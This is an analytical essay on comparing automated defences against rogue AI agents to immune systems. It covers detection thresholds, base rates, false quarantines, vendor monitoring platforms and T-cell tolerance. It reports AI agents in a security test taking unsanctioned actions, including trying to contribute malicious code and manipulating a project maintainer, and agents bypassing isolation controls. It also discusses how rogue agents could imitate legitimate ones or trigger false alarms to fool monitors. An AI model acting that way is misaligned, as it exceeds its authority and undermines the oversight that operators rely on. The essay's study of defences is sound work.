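# Autoimmunity and the immune-system analogy for autonomous AI defence

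## Immune systems, rogue AI and the defences proposed against it

An immune system is the set of barriers, cells and molecules that an animal uses to fight infection. People who defend computers have long compared their work to it, as the term "computer virus" suggests. The comparison has recently returned in debates about rogue AI, meaning AI systems that act outside the control of the people responsible for them, whether or not they copy themselves. Technology companies now offer automated systems that monitor AI agents (programs in which an AI model carries out a task by itself using tools such as a web browser or a database) and cut off those that misbehave. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) went further and urged the United States to build a "digital immune system".

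Immune systems can also attack the bodies they protect. In type 1 diabetes, for example, immune cells destroy the pancreatic cells that make insulin. Defences against rogue AI that share the strengths of immune systems may share this fault too. A defence fast and sensitive enough to stop rogue AI might also attack legitimate users and legitimate agents, meaning agents that act within the authority their users or operators gave them.

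### What an immune system does

Bacteria and viruses multiply fast, so an immune system has to find them while they are few. It has to pick them out from trillions of the body's own cells, though it may never have encountered them before, and stop them without seriously damaging the tissue around them. It does this with no organ in charge. In *Principles of Security*, a report for a US Navy strategy group, the complexity researchers Stacey and Bar-Yam (2013) treated these as requirements for any security system, in a body or on a network. They divided the immune response into three layers: barriers such as the skin, responses to damage that affects many cells at once, and a fine-grained search for individual harmful cells and molecules.

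Immunologists more often divide immunity into two kinds, innate and adaptive. Innate immunity is ready from birth and acts within minutes or hours. Its cells react to signs of injury and to features that many microbes share, such as the material of bacterial cell walls. Adaptive immunity takes several days to build up against a new microbe, but it targets that microbe specifically, and the resulting immune memory can last for years.

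The adaptive side depends on two kinds of white blood cell, B cells and T cells. An antigen is any molecule, or piece of one, that these cells can recognise. B cells produce antibodies, Y-shaped proteins that stick to a matching antigen and either block the invader or mark it for other cells to eat. T cells work by contact. Killer T cells check the protein fragments that other cells display on their surfaces and destroy any cell whose fragments they recognise. This is how the body deals with a virus that has already entered its cells. Helper T cells release signals that strengthen or steer the immune response.

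Each B cell and T cell recognises antigens with receptors of a particular shape. The body makes these receptors largely at random, by shuffling segments of genes as each cell develops. As a result, a person can have a receptor ready for a virus that did not exist last year, but some receptors will also fit the body's own molecules. Nothing in an antigen's chemistry marks it as foreign. Fragments of influenza virus and proteins from pollen are antigens, and insulin is also an antigen to a T cell whose receptors fit it.

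Stacey and Bar-Yam described the general scheme in terms that also apply to computers. A detector reduces the many things it might encounter to a smaller set of templates, which the system sorts into threats and non-threats. A match with a threat template triggers action. In the immune system, detection and action are separate functions, and the body must carefully regulate the link between them so that it can act without damaging itself.

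### Four kinds of self-inflicted harm

Security writers often use "autoimmunity" for any damage that a defence does to its own side, so the word covers at least four problems with different causes.

Autoimmunity, in the strict sense, occurs when a defence mistakes part of the self for a threat and attacks it. For a body, the self is its own tissue, which the immune system attacks in type 1 diabetes. For a company, the self is its systems, users and agents. A monitor that mistook the company's accounting agent for an intruder and shut it down would be an example of autoimmunity.

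In an allergy, the immune system correctly recognises a harmless substance, such as pollen or peanut protein, as foreign but wrongly treats it as dangerous.

Immunopathology is damage caused by an immune response to a real threat when that response is too strong or too broad. In hepatitis B, for example, T cells cause much of the liver injury by killing infected liver cells. A defence that disconnected an entire hospital network to stop one rogue agent would do the same kind of harm, even though it had identified its target correctly.

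A defence can also do harm by malfunctioning, without misidentifying anything as a threat. Leukaemia, a cancer of the cells that produce white blood cells, harms the body in this way. The software equivalent is a bug in a security program that crashes the computer.

These kinds of harm need different remedies. A perfect list of everything a company owns would end autoimmunity proper but would not affect the other three. Immunopathology requires limits on force. Malfunction can be handled with ordinary engineering, such as testing an update on a few machines before sending it to all of them.

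For AI agents, the case that resembles allergy may be the most common. For example, a traveller might send an agent to an airline's website to compare fares. The agent is foreign to the airline's systems and new to its defences, but harmless. The airline can register its own agents in advance, but not every agent a customer might send, so better self-recognition does little for the traveller. There is also less incentive to avoid this mistake than there is in a body. An allergic reaction harms the body that produces it, but an airline that wrongly blocks a stranger's agent loses perhaps one sale, and most of the harm falls on the stranger.

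### Rogue AI and the measures of detection

The definition of rogue AI covers both a system that spreads from server to server and an agent that takes a single unauthorised action. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, described an example of the second kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These included an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public open-source project and a campaign to manipulate a project maintainer into giving approval. No agent had to escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, because the agents could already do more than their operators had intended. Bhushan contrasted this with OpenAI's research evaluations,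 in which models bypassed the isolation controls and reached other organisations' systems.

NVIDIA uses the term "agent drift" for an agent's movement away from its instructions. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) lists the mundane causes that the company gives: ambiguous prompts, policy restrictions, bugs, missing tools and long-running tasks. Drift is closer to cancer than to infection, because the agent is still the same program, with the same passwords, as before it drifted. A defence therefore has to detect it by its behaviour.

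It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026, ranging from bypassing guardrails to hijacking websites. Without a count of all the runs in which nothing went wrong, we can't calculate the rate of such incidents, and a detector's performance depends on that rate.

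A detector's sensitivity is the share of real threats that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real threats.

The British test shows how much the base rate depends on what one counts as a case. If each run is a case, the base rate is about 8 per cent (10 in 122). It is far lower for a monitor that classifies single actions, since the 19 bad actions were a small share of everything the agents did across all 122 runs. The test was also a hacking challenge, and agents that book meetings or reconcile invoices presumably take bad actions less often. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, so a developer who measures it in one setting cannot promise the same figure in another.

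### Defences now on offer

A counter-rogue defence is any automated system that detects, blocks, isolates or destroys rogue AI. The defences companies have built or researchers have discussed differ mainly in how far they reach.

Safeguards have the narrowest reach of the proposed defences because they depend on the model's host. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests or place a filter in front of it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal parameters, can run it without these safeguards. An agent built on a hosted model has to return to that model for each new step, so safeguards can stop agents as well as people. They can also stop defenders. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reported that limits on Anthropic's Mythos model blocked the AI company Hugging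 Face, which was investigating a break-in by OpenAI agents.

Some monitors can also quarantine an agent. To quarantine an agent, account or program is to cut it off from resources without destroying it. NVIDIA launched the most prominent such system, its Open Agent Safety Platform, on 28 September 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compared the platform to the web browser, which became safe when it stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page in its own sandbox. The company wants similar controls for agents that work even if an agent ignores its instructions.

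The platform has two parts. The first, OpenShell, runs each agent in a sandbox. It denies access by default and grants only the permissions that the agent's declared task requires, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page. A supervisor program outside the sandbox checks every outgoing request against a written policy. For some types of traffic, it can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor also holds the real passwords, so the agent never has them. Another component uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within the operator's limits. If they do not, it gives a specific example of an action that would exceed those limits.

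The second part, Sentry, monitors the agent from separate hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (2026), it runs on a BlueField-4, a processor on the machine's only path to the AI model. This position is well chosen, because an agent cut off from its model cannot work out what to do next. Sentry reads the traffic between agent and model and examines the memory of the environment in which the agent runs. The agent cannot alter or disable Sentry.

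The Associated Press, in *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026), quoted Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president: "It can quarantine a suspicious agent in milliseconds." NVIDIA said more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were using the platform at its launch. Suspicion is a matter of degree, but the company's wording, as Bomey quoted it, describes a factual test: Sentry quarantines agents that "attempt to move outside their boundaries". The system may well use both criteria, since the machine-written summary at the top of NVIDIA's October post mentions AI models that classify agents' communications to detect "behavioral drift". Like any detector, such a classifier has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate.

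Fixed rules do not remove the problem either, because they depend on how well someone writes the policy. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told the Associated Press that the platform was a step in the right direction but asked what a good policy would be. A useful agent needs access to real resources, he said, and giving it only the minimum is "tricky and non-trivial". If the policy is too narrow, the system will follow its rules and stop an honest agent. Quarantine at least leaves that agent intact, though interrupting it halfway through a task such as a payroll run can still cause problems.

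Other companies are taking a similar approach. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* that Microsoft's new security tools treat AI agents as insider threats, a term from office security for employees who misuse the access their employer gave them. Bomey and Sabin found companies across the security industry using AI to detect threats and repair flaws automatically, because hackers and rogue agents now act faster than defenders who rely on people alone.

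The most far-reaching defence is AI that disables other AI, on machines the defender may not own. The research organisation RAND has examined this option for extreme cases. Stacey and Bar-Yam proposed a milder version in a 2008 report. They argued that attackers had a built-in advantage because malicious programs copied themselves across the internet and security programs did not. They therefore wanted self-propagating but non-destructive security software, and internet routers that would regulate traffic. They accepted that this would curtail the freedom of any computer to contact any other, a right they would limit "as best as possible, to those who do not cause damage". Much depends on how accurately the system can make that distinction, because an error by a program that roams the network affects someone who never chose the defence and may not know it exists, whereas an error by a safeguard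 results in a refusal to a user.

### Nouri's case for a digital immune system

Nouri's essay, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in August 2025, is mostly about people who misuse AI, and only secondarily about AI that acts on its own. He started with two policies he thought inadequate. The first is containment, in which the United States denies its rivals advanced chips. China has responded by building its own chips, data centres and models. The second is reliance on AI developers to make their models safe. Nouri granted that this helps, since safeguards such as Anthropic's would block a user who asked how to make sarin gas. But users find ways to disguise requests, and he noted that in test attacks Anthropic's Opus 4 model had given detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses. Such controls don't apply to freely available models at all.

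He therefore proposed a third policy, which he called defensive AI. Developers would train models on large records of normal activity and known attacks, so that the models could flag departures from normal and contain or neutralise the threat. On a power grid, such a model could detect abnormal voltages before they damage equipment. In a laboratory that makes DNA to order, it could compare each requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production on a match. He asked the US government to pay for research, set standards with industry, and help small utilities and schools install the resulting systems.

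Nouri's argument depends heavily on speed. AI is easy to copy and spreads at the pace of the internet, so export controls and pledges cannot keep up with it. Defensive AI can, in his account, because it works in real time, "responding before humans even know something is wrong". Banks already flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. The incidents of 2026 have made his premise look stronger than it did when he wrote. But a defence that acts this quickly can also act on a false alarm before anyone is able to correct it. Speed is a good reason to let a machine pause a suspicious process at once, but a much weaker reason to let it destroy one, because a paused process can wait for a human decision.

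A defence that learns what is normal can mistake unusual activity for harmful activity. For example, a vaccine laboratory has good reason to order fragments of a pathogen, and an engineer who reroutes power during a storm produces readings that are rare on the grid. A newly released agent is also unusual by definition, whether or not it is harmful.

Nouri never mentions false alarms, or the people and programs that a defence might wrongly block. He comes closest when he calls for rigorous testing, so that organisations can trust that a defensive agent "will reliably protect them", but a system could pass such a test by catching every attack while also halting legitimate orders every day. Some of his other requests would help indirectly. For example, he wants the scientists, engineers and operators who know each system to shape the tools, and they would be among the first to notice if the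 tools kept interrupting their work. His biological comparisons include pathogens that evolve to evade vaccines but leave out autoimmune disease. He cites bank fraud detection as a success without saying how many honest payments the banks refuse. A customer whose card is declined can phone the bank, but Nouri proposes no equivalent for a laboratory or utility that his defences stop by mistake.

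## Detection theory: why greater sensitivity means more attacks on the self

The builders of a defence against rogue AI have to decide how suspicious an agent must look before the defence acts against it, just as a bank has to decide when to refuse a payment that might be fraudulent. The detector reduces its observations to a score, and a score above a threshold triggers a response. Signal detection theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such thresholds. Engineers have applied it to detecting intruders on computer networks, and biologists have applied it to immune systems.

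### Thresholds and overlapping signals

Suppose a monitor scores each agent for suspicious behaviour. Legitimate agents' scores form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and rogue agents' scores form a curve of the same shape with a mean of 2. The curves overlap because some legitimate agents do odd things and some rogue agents behave normally most of the time. Any threshold in the overlap will miss some rogue agents and flag some legitimate ones. The table gives the results for three thresholds, and the last column shows the effect of a better signal that moves the rogue agents' mean to 4.

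| Threshold | False-positive rate | Sensitivity (rogue mean 2) | Sensitivity (rogue mean 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |

With the weaker signal, lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 raises sensitivity from 50 to 97.7 per cent, but the monitor then flags half of all legitimate agents. With the better signal, the monitor reaches the same sensitivity while flagging only 2.3 per cent of legitimate agents. Moving the threshold alone gives the defender no new information about any agent, so reducing one kind of error increases the other.

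A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every threshold. Every ROC curve has the same two endpoints, because a detector that flags nothing scores zero on both measures and one that flags everything scores 100 per cent on both. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the second endpoint with the rule that anything with a large red nose is a clown, which identifies every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve, while a better signal raises the curve.

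Immune systems face the same tradeoff. An animal's immune system becomes more sensitive if its cells need less stimulation to activate, or if their receptors match antigens more loosely, but both changes also make attacks on the animal's own tissue more likely. *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history* (Downie, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that immune cells that react more strongly to foreign antigens also react more strongly to the body's own. According to *Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity* (2025), the sequences of self and foreign protein fragments have almost indistinguishable distributions, so the immune system must also use other information. In *Biological and clinical implications of a model of surveillance immunity*, Willmann and Moita (2025) propose that it combines the detection of microbes with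 signs of disruption to the body's normal functioning.

### Sensitivity and the strength of the response

Defences can vary in how forcefully they attack what they detect, as well as in how readily they detect it. Metcalf and Graham (2018), in *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences*, included both in one mathematical model to explain why female birds and mammals often detect pathogens more readily, while males tend to attack infected cells more forcefully.

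In their model, an animal has a probability *i* of being infected in a given period, and its immune system either responds or does not. Leaving a healthy body alone costs nothing. Each of the other three outcomes adds to the animal's risk of death:

- a response when there is no infection adds μ_i, the cost of autoimmunity;
- an infection that goes undetected adds μ_d;
- a response to a real infection adds μ_id, the cost of immunopathology.

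Metcalf and Graham themselves use "immunopathology" for the damage in both the first and the last case.

The model links sensitivity to the false-positive rate *f* by a simple curve:

sensitivity = 1 − e^(−γ*f*)

The parameter γ measures how well the immune system can tell infection from health. If γ is 4, a false-positive rate of 10 per cent allows a sensitivity of only 33 per cent. If γ is 8, the same false-positive rate allows 55 per cent. Metcalf and Graham then found the setting that gives the animal the best chance of survival. Their formula, rearranged to give the best false-positive rate, is:

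*f** = (1/γ) × ln[γ × *i*/(1 − *i*) × (μ_d − μ_id)/μ_i]

The best false-positive rate therefore rises when infection is more likely or a response prevents more harm, and falls when false attacks do more damage. Downie and colleagues used illustrative values of 0.3 for μ_d, 0.01 for μ_id, 0.1 for μ_i and 4 for γ. At an infection risk of 20 per cent, the best immune system then has a false-positive rate of 27 per cent and a sensitivity of 66 per cent. At a risk of 60 per cent, the false-positive rate rises to 71 per cent and the sensitivity to 94 per cent.

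If the infection risk is below about 8 per cent, the formula gives a negative number, which means the animal would do best never to respond. This is because the evidence in this example is weak. When γ is 4, an infected body is only four times as likely as a healthy one to produce even the most suspicious signal. A defence against rare threats needs signals that harmless cases almost never produce.

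The second tradeoff is that a stronger response controls the pathogen better but does more damage to the body. When Metcalf and Graham combined this with the tradeoff in detection, they found two good strategies: high sensitivity with a mild response, and low sensitivity with a strong one. An immune system with both high sensitivity and a strong response would harm the body too often.

The case for low sensitivity and great force rests on a questionable assumption in the model's equations, that a stronger response also reduces deaths from infections the immune system has failed to detect. That may be a reasonable approximation for an infection the body detects late, but a strong quarantine does nothing against a rogue agent that is never detected. The case for high sensitivity and a mild response applies more easily to computers. A monitor that only pauses agents can act against many more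 of them than one that deletes them, because a mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken deletion.

These two strategies resemble the differences between the sexes, but the immune tradeoffs alone led to the wrong prediction about which sex would adopt which. The model matched the observed pattern only after Metcalf and Graham added the risks that parents run while raising young. It predicts similar sensitivity in male and female swans, which share parenting, and greater sensitivity in male seahorses, which carry the young. Metcalf and Graham suggested testing this by measuring the dose of pathogen that activates each sex's immune cells. Until someone does, the model shows what would be best under its assumptions but provides little evidence of how closely real animals approach it.

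Downie and colleagues extended the model to animals whose risk of infection changes with age, using population records for 129 species, mostly vertebrates. They looked for the level of sensitivity that made each population grow fastest. When infection was most common before maturity, species that matured late did best with greater sensitivity, presumably because they spent longer at high risk. This effect reversed when infection was most common after maturity, as did the effect of a long reproductive life. When the risk was the same at every age, neither trait affected the best level of sensitivity.

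An immune system with one setting for life may therefore look too aggressive at some ages and too lax at others, even if no other single setting would be better for the animal. The same would be true of a computer defence that had to keep one threshold through both quiet months and waves of attack. A fair assessment of such a defence would have to cover the whole period.

### Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

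Even a detector with a very low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson showed this for intrusion detection, the automated search for attackers on a computer network. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers that together record a million security log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day and estimated that each would leave traces in about ten entries. If every ten entries count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions.

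If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, there will be about two true alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of 66 per cent. If it catches only 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, precision falls to 58 per cent. But if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, there will be 100 false alarms a day and precision will be about 2 per cent. When threats are this rare, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity.

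Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and 1,000 times too high. At his imagined site, between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been genuine. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour did worst. A few others came close to the required rate, though he doubted that tests on limited data would predict their performance in the field. The testers in one evaluation introduced new kinds of attack, but he suspected that they kept the harmless traffic much the same and so never tested the detectors on new, harmless activity.

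Axelsson acknowledged that his figures are assumptions, and the answer depends on what counts as one event, as it did in the British test of AI agents. The direction of his argument is harder to dispute. He expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions, which would lower the base rate further. A growing population of mostly harmless AI agents would have the same effect.

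The immune system has a comparable problem. The body discards many new T cells that react to its own antigens, and the more of these antigens there are, the more likely a given T cell is to match one by accident. *Is the exquisite specificity of lymphocytes generated by thymic selection* (2024) calculates how many T-cell types the body must make at random to have enough left after these are discarded. The number is smallest when the chance that a receptor matches any one antigen is 1/*S*, where *S* is the number of self antigens. Receptors therefore have to be highly specific largely because the body has so many antigens of its own. If they were ten times less selective than 1/*S*, the formula implies that the body would have to make about 800 times as many types to recognise foreign antigens equally well.

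### When a false alarm is worth its cost

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, who studies the evolution of disease, argued that frequent false alarms, which Axelsson treated as a failure, may be a sign of good design. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) compared the body's defences to household smoke alarms, which go off when someone burns toast because a missed fire would be much worse. Johnson (2013) made the same comparison and pointed out that manufacturers deliberately set smoke alarms to go off more often than seems necessary.

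Nesse's example is an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and failing to run from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the probability of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. Of the noises that only just justify running, 99 in 100 will be harmless.

The general rule compares the costs of the two possible errors. Let C_FP be the cost of a false attack, C_FN the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that the target is a threat, given the evidence. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the target is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. A defence should therefore act when:

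*p* > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false attack, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. Nesse's rule gives the same result in a slightly different form, because he counts the effort of running even when there is a lion.

With a threshold of 1 per cent, fewer than 99 per cent of all responses are false, because some noises are loud enough to leave little doubt. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse (2005) calculated the share of false responses when the bell curves for dangerous and harmless cues are two standard deviations apart and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a response. If the two kinds of cue are equally common, half of all responses are false. If only one cue in ten is dangerous, 89 per cent are false, and separating the curves by four standard deviations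 lowers this to 65 per cent. On Nesse's assumptions, the better signal also lowers the share of harmless cues that trigger a response from 91 per cent to about 21 per cent, although he wrote that this false-positive rate stays the same.

Axelsson and Nesse can both be right because they had different responders in mind. Axelsson's alarms go to a security officer with other work to do. Drawing on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, he expected such a person to stop trusting a detector well before half its alarms were false. The alarms in Nesse's examples trigger a reflex. An autonomous defence is closer to the reflex, since it can respond to its ten-thousandth alarm as it did to its first. Automation therefore makes it practical to act on very weak evidence, and it shifts the burden of false alarms from the security officer to the agents that the defence stops.

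### An invented example with 10 million agents

The following invented figures show how the rule would apply to a counter-rogue defence. A network hosts 10 million AI agents, of which 100 are rogue. The defence has a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and it quarantines every agent it flags.

Suppose a defence system monitors 10 million agents, of which 100 are rogue. It stops 99 of the rogue agents, but also 0.1 per cent of the 9,999,900 legitimate ones, or about 10,000. Its precision, the share of stopped agents that are rogue, is 99/10,099, or about 1 per cent.

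Suppose that a missed rogue agent does 1,000 times as much harm as a false quarantine. If each false quarantine counts as one unit of harm, the defence causes about 10,000 units and lets through one rogue agent, which causes another 1,000, for a total of about 11,000. Without the defence, the 100 rogue agents would cause 100,000. Acting on every alarm is therefore right, even though about 99 of every 100 quarantined agents are innocent. The decision rule gives the same answer, because the 1 per cent probability that a flagged agent is rogue is well above the threshold of 0.1 per cent. Acting on every alarm remains right as long as a miss does more than about 101 times as much harm as a false quarantine.

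Even a well-set defence can thus attack the self, and a count of innocent victims does not by itself show that the defence has malfunctioned. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* (2021) applies this reasoning to immune reactions that seem out of proportion to an infection. An optimally regulated system will sometimes overreact, even to the point of harming the individual.

However, an operator could use the same argument to excuse a badly set defence. Even an ideal defence would make many mistakes, but that does not show that a particular defence is ideal, so the operator still has to show that the estimates of harm and probability behind the threshold are roughly right. The comparison of totals also does not show that 0.1 per cent is the best false-positive rate. Some flagged agents will have scored only just above the threshold, and a slightly higher threshold might release thousands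 of them while letting through very few rogues.

The threshold also rises with the severity of the response. Suppose that wrongly deleting an agent does as much harm as 50 false quarantines, while a miss still does as much harm as 1,000. The threshold for deletion is then 50/1,050, or nearly 5 per cent. The alarm in the example, with its probability of 1 per cent, would justify a quarantine but not a deletion.

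### Uncertain base rates and uneven costs

The conclusion of the example depends on knowing that there are 100 rogue agents. If there were only ten, the same detector would stop about ten rogues and still quarantine about 10,000 legitimate agents. The harm would come to about 10,100 units, slightly more than the 10,000 units with no defence.

The reason is clearest in the general form of the rule, which Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, set out for animals avoiding predators. It starts from the base rate *b* and asks how much more likely the evidence must be to come from a threat than from a harmless case:

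required ratio = (1 − *b*)/*b* × C_FP/C_FN

With 100 rogue agents, a rogue agent must be about 100 times as likely as a legitimate one to produce the evidence. With ten, it must be about 1,000 times as likely. A rogue agent is 990 times as likely as a legitimate one to set off this detector (99 per cent against 0.1 per cent), which is ample if there are 100 rogue agents but just short if there are ten. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, a forum essay on the same model, lists three things a rational person can get wrong and so choose the wrong threshold: the base rate, the ratio of costs and the distribution of the signals. All three are open to dispute for rogue AI.

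A defence can also corrupt its own estimate of the base rate. If the operator in the example counted every quarantined agent as rogue, the count would be 10,099, about 100 times the true number. An operator who believed this figure would lower the threshold, flag more legitimate agents, and treat those flags as further evidence of danger. Nesse suggested that panic disorder works this way. After a false alarm, people react as though they had escaped a real danger, which makes another panic attack more likely. Erbacher argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. Doing so would also be a way to stop this spiral in an autonomous defence.

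A successful check also lowers the base rate of rogue agents. Suppose that the operator releases the legitimate agents, no new rogue agents appear, and the defence checks every agent again the next day. Only one rogue agent remains, but the second check will again quarantine about 10,000 legitimate agents, which is no longer worth it to catch at most one rogue. If the checks continued daily for a year and the errors on different days were independent, about 31 per cent of legitimate agents would be wrongly quarantined at least once.

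Trimmer and colleagues modelled an animal that repeatedly chooses between foraging and fleeing while it builds up enough energy to reproduce. Foraging risks death if a predator is near, and fleeing uses up some of the animal's reserves. In this model, the animal should demand stronger evidence before fleeing when predators are common, because it has to eat eventually and the predators will still be there. The usual theory implies the opposite. The model's result reverses if the danger is likely to pass soon, or if fleeing does not deplete its reserves. A hospital that relied on AI agents to schedule operations could be in a similar position. It could suspend the agents during a brief attack, but if the threat lasted for months, it would have to let agents work even if they looked somewhat suspicious.

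A further difficulty arises when the two kinds of error harm different people, as with the airline that blocks a traveller's agent. Suppose that a network operator bears all the harm of a miss but only a tenth of the harm of a false quarantine. If it considers only its own losses, it will act in the example when the probability of a threat is about 0.01 per cent, instead of the 0.1 per cent that would apply if it counted everyone's losses. The lower threshold would suit the operator but subject other people to too many false quarantines.

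The example also assumed that 10,000 false quarantines do 10,000 times as much harm as one. This is plausible if they affect unrelated users who can each wait an hour, but not if they all affect copies of one agent that runs a payment system. With 10 million agents, an average false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent could mean 10,000 wrongly stopped every day, or none for 999 days and then all 10 million at once. The decision rule treats these two patterns as equally harmful. The second is possible in software because many copies of an agent can share the feature that a detector mistakes for a threat.

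### Rogue agents that imitate legitimate ones

*security mindset fire alarms and trigger signatures*, an essay on warning systems for advanced AI, points out that most fire alarms do not have to detect fires that someone is trying to hide. It gives one exception, the smoke detector in an aircraft lavatory, which passengers are legally forbidden to tamper with. Pathogens are closer to this exception. Metcalf and Graham attribute the overlap between host and pathogen molecules to natural selection, which favours pathogens that resemble their hosts. A rogue agent could likewise learn to copy the timing, wording and tool use of legitimate agents.

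When rogue agents imitate legitimate ones, the two curves overlap more. In the table above, when the rogue agents' mean score is 2, a monitor that catches 97.7 per cent of them also flags half of the legitimate agents. If imitation lowered that mean to 1, the monitor would have to flag 84 per cent of legitimate agents to catch the same share of rogue ones.

Lowering the threshold to recover lost sensitivity can be a mistake. Suppose that imitation cuts the sensitivity of the defence in the 10-million-agent example from 99 to 50 per cent. At the old threshold, it still stops 50 rogue agents, and total harm is about 60,000 units, compared with 100,000 with no defence. If restoring 99 per cent sensitivity raised the false-positive rate to 1 per cent, the defence would quarantine about 100,000 legitimate agents, and total harm would be about 101,000 units, more than with no defence. Metcalf and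 Graham found a similar pattern in their model, where an animal that becomes worse at telling self from pathogen should accept more false alarms when infection is common and dangerous, but fewer when infection is rare and false attacks are harmful.

Imitation has limits, since a rogue agent that behaved exactly like a legitimate one would do no harm. At some point it has to copy itself, steal something or disobey an instruction, but it can choose when. Axelsson mentions old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could also set off false alarms on purpose, so that the defence did the damage by quarantining legitimate agents.

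One response to poor detection is to rely on it less. Kamiya, Oña and colleagues (2016), in *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence*, simulated animals that divided their resources between defences that are always active and defences that start only after detection. When parasites could evolve to escape the animals' receptors, they became more diverse and harder to detect, and the animals evolved to depend more on constant defence. The animals did not make this shift when parasites could escape only the molecules that kill them. For AI agents, the equivalent of constant defence is a restriction that applies to all of them. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, denies access by default.

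*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in a model of computer networks. The defender divides a budget between hardening machines against attack and cleaning up compromised ones. As the signals that reveal a compromised machine improve, the best plan shifts towards prevention, so a defender with poor detection should spend relatively more on cleaning up. A likely explanation is that accurate signals make each clean-up more effective, which frees money for hardening. In the animal simulation, by contrast, an undetected parasite triggers no response. Which model fits rogue AI better depends on whether defenders can clean a system without knowing for certain that it is compromised, for example by resetting every agent to a trusted copy at regular intervals.

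## Evidence from biology and medicine

Because the body makes T-cell receptors largely at random, it constantly produces T cells that could attack its own tissue. Several restraints on these cells keep most people from ever developing an autoimmune disease. Immunologists discovered many of these restraints by studying mice and patients in whom one had failed, and these cases also show how much damage an immune system can do when one fails.

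### How the body restrains its T cells

T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone. Cells there display fragments of the body's own proteins, and a young T cell that binds strongly to one of these fragments dies. Immunologists call this negative selection. Two groups demonstrated it in mice in the late 1980s, according to *Immune tolerance* (2025), the background paper to that year's Nobel Prize in medicine.

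Negative selection removes only T cells that react to proteins they encounter in the thymus, but many proteins are normally made in a single organ, as insulin is in the pancreas. The protein made by a gene called AIRE (for "autoimmune regulator") switches on the genes for insulin and many other such proteins in certain thymus cells, so young T cells encounter them before entering the blood.

Even so, many self-reactive cells survive deletion in the thymus. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Clonal Deletion Prunes but Does Not Eliminate Self-Specific αβ CD8+ T Lymphocytes*, looked for killer T cells that recognise a protein fragment encoded on the Y chromosome, which is self to men and foreign to women. These cells were still about a third as common in men's blood as in women's. If that fragment is typical, deletion removes perhaps two-thirds of the killer T cells that could attack a given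 self antigen. Stricter deletion would remove more, but it would also discard cells whose receptors might match a virus.

To attack, the T cells that escape need both a matching antigen and a signal from an antigen-presenting cell, an immune cell that displays protein fragments to T cells. When an antigen-presenting cell detects microbes or injury, it puts more CD80 and CD86 molecules on its surface. These bind to CD28, a receptor on the T cell, and this "co-stimulation" permits the T cell to act. In 1987 Marc Jenkins and Ronald Schwartz of the US National Institutes of Health found that T cells which recognised their antigen without co-stimulation stopped responding to it, a state called anergy. A self-reactive T cell that meets its antigen in healthy tissue therefore tends to lose its ability to attack.

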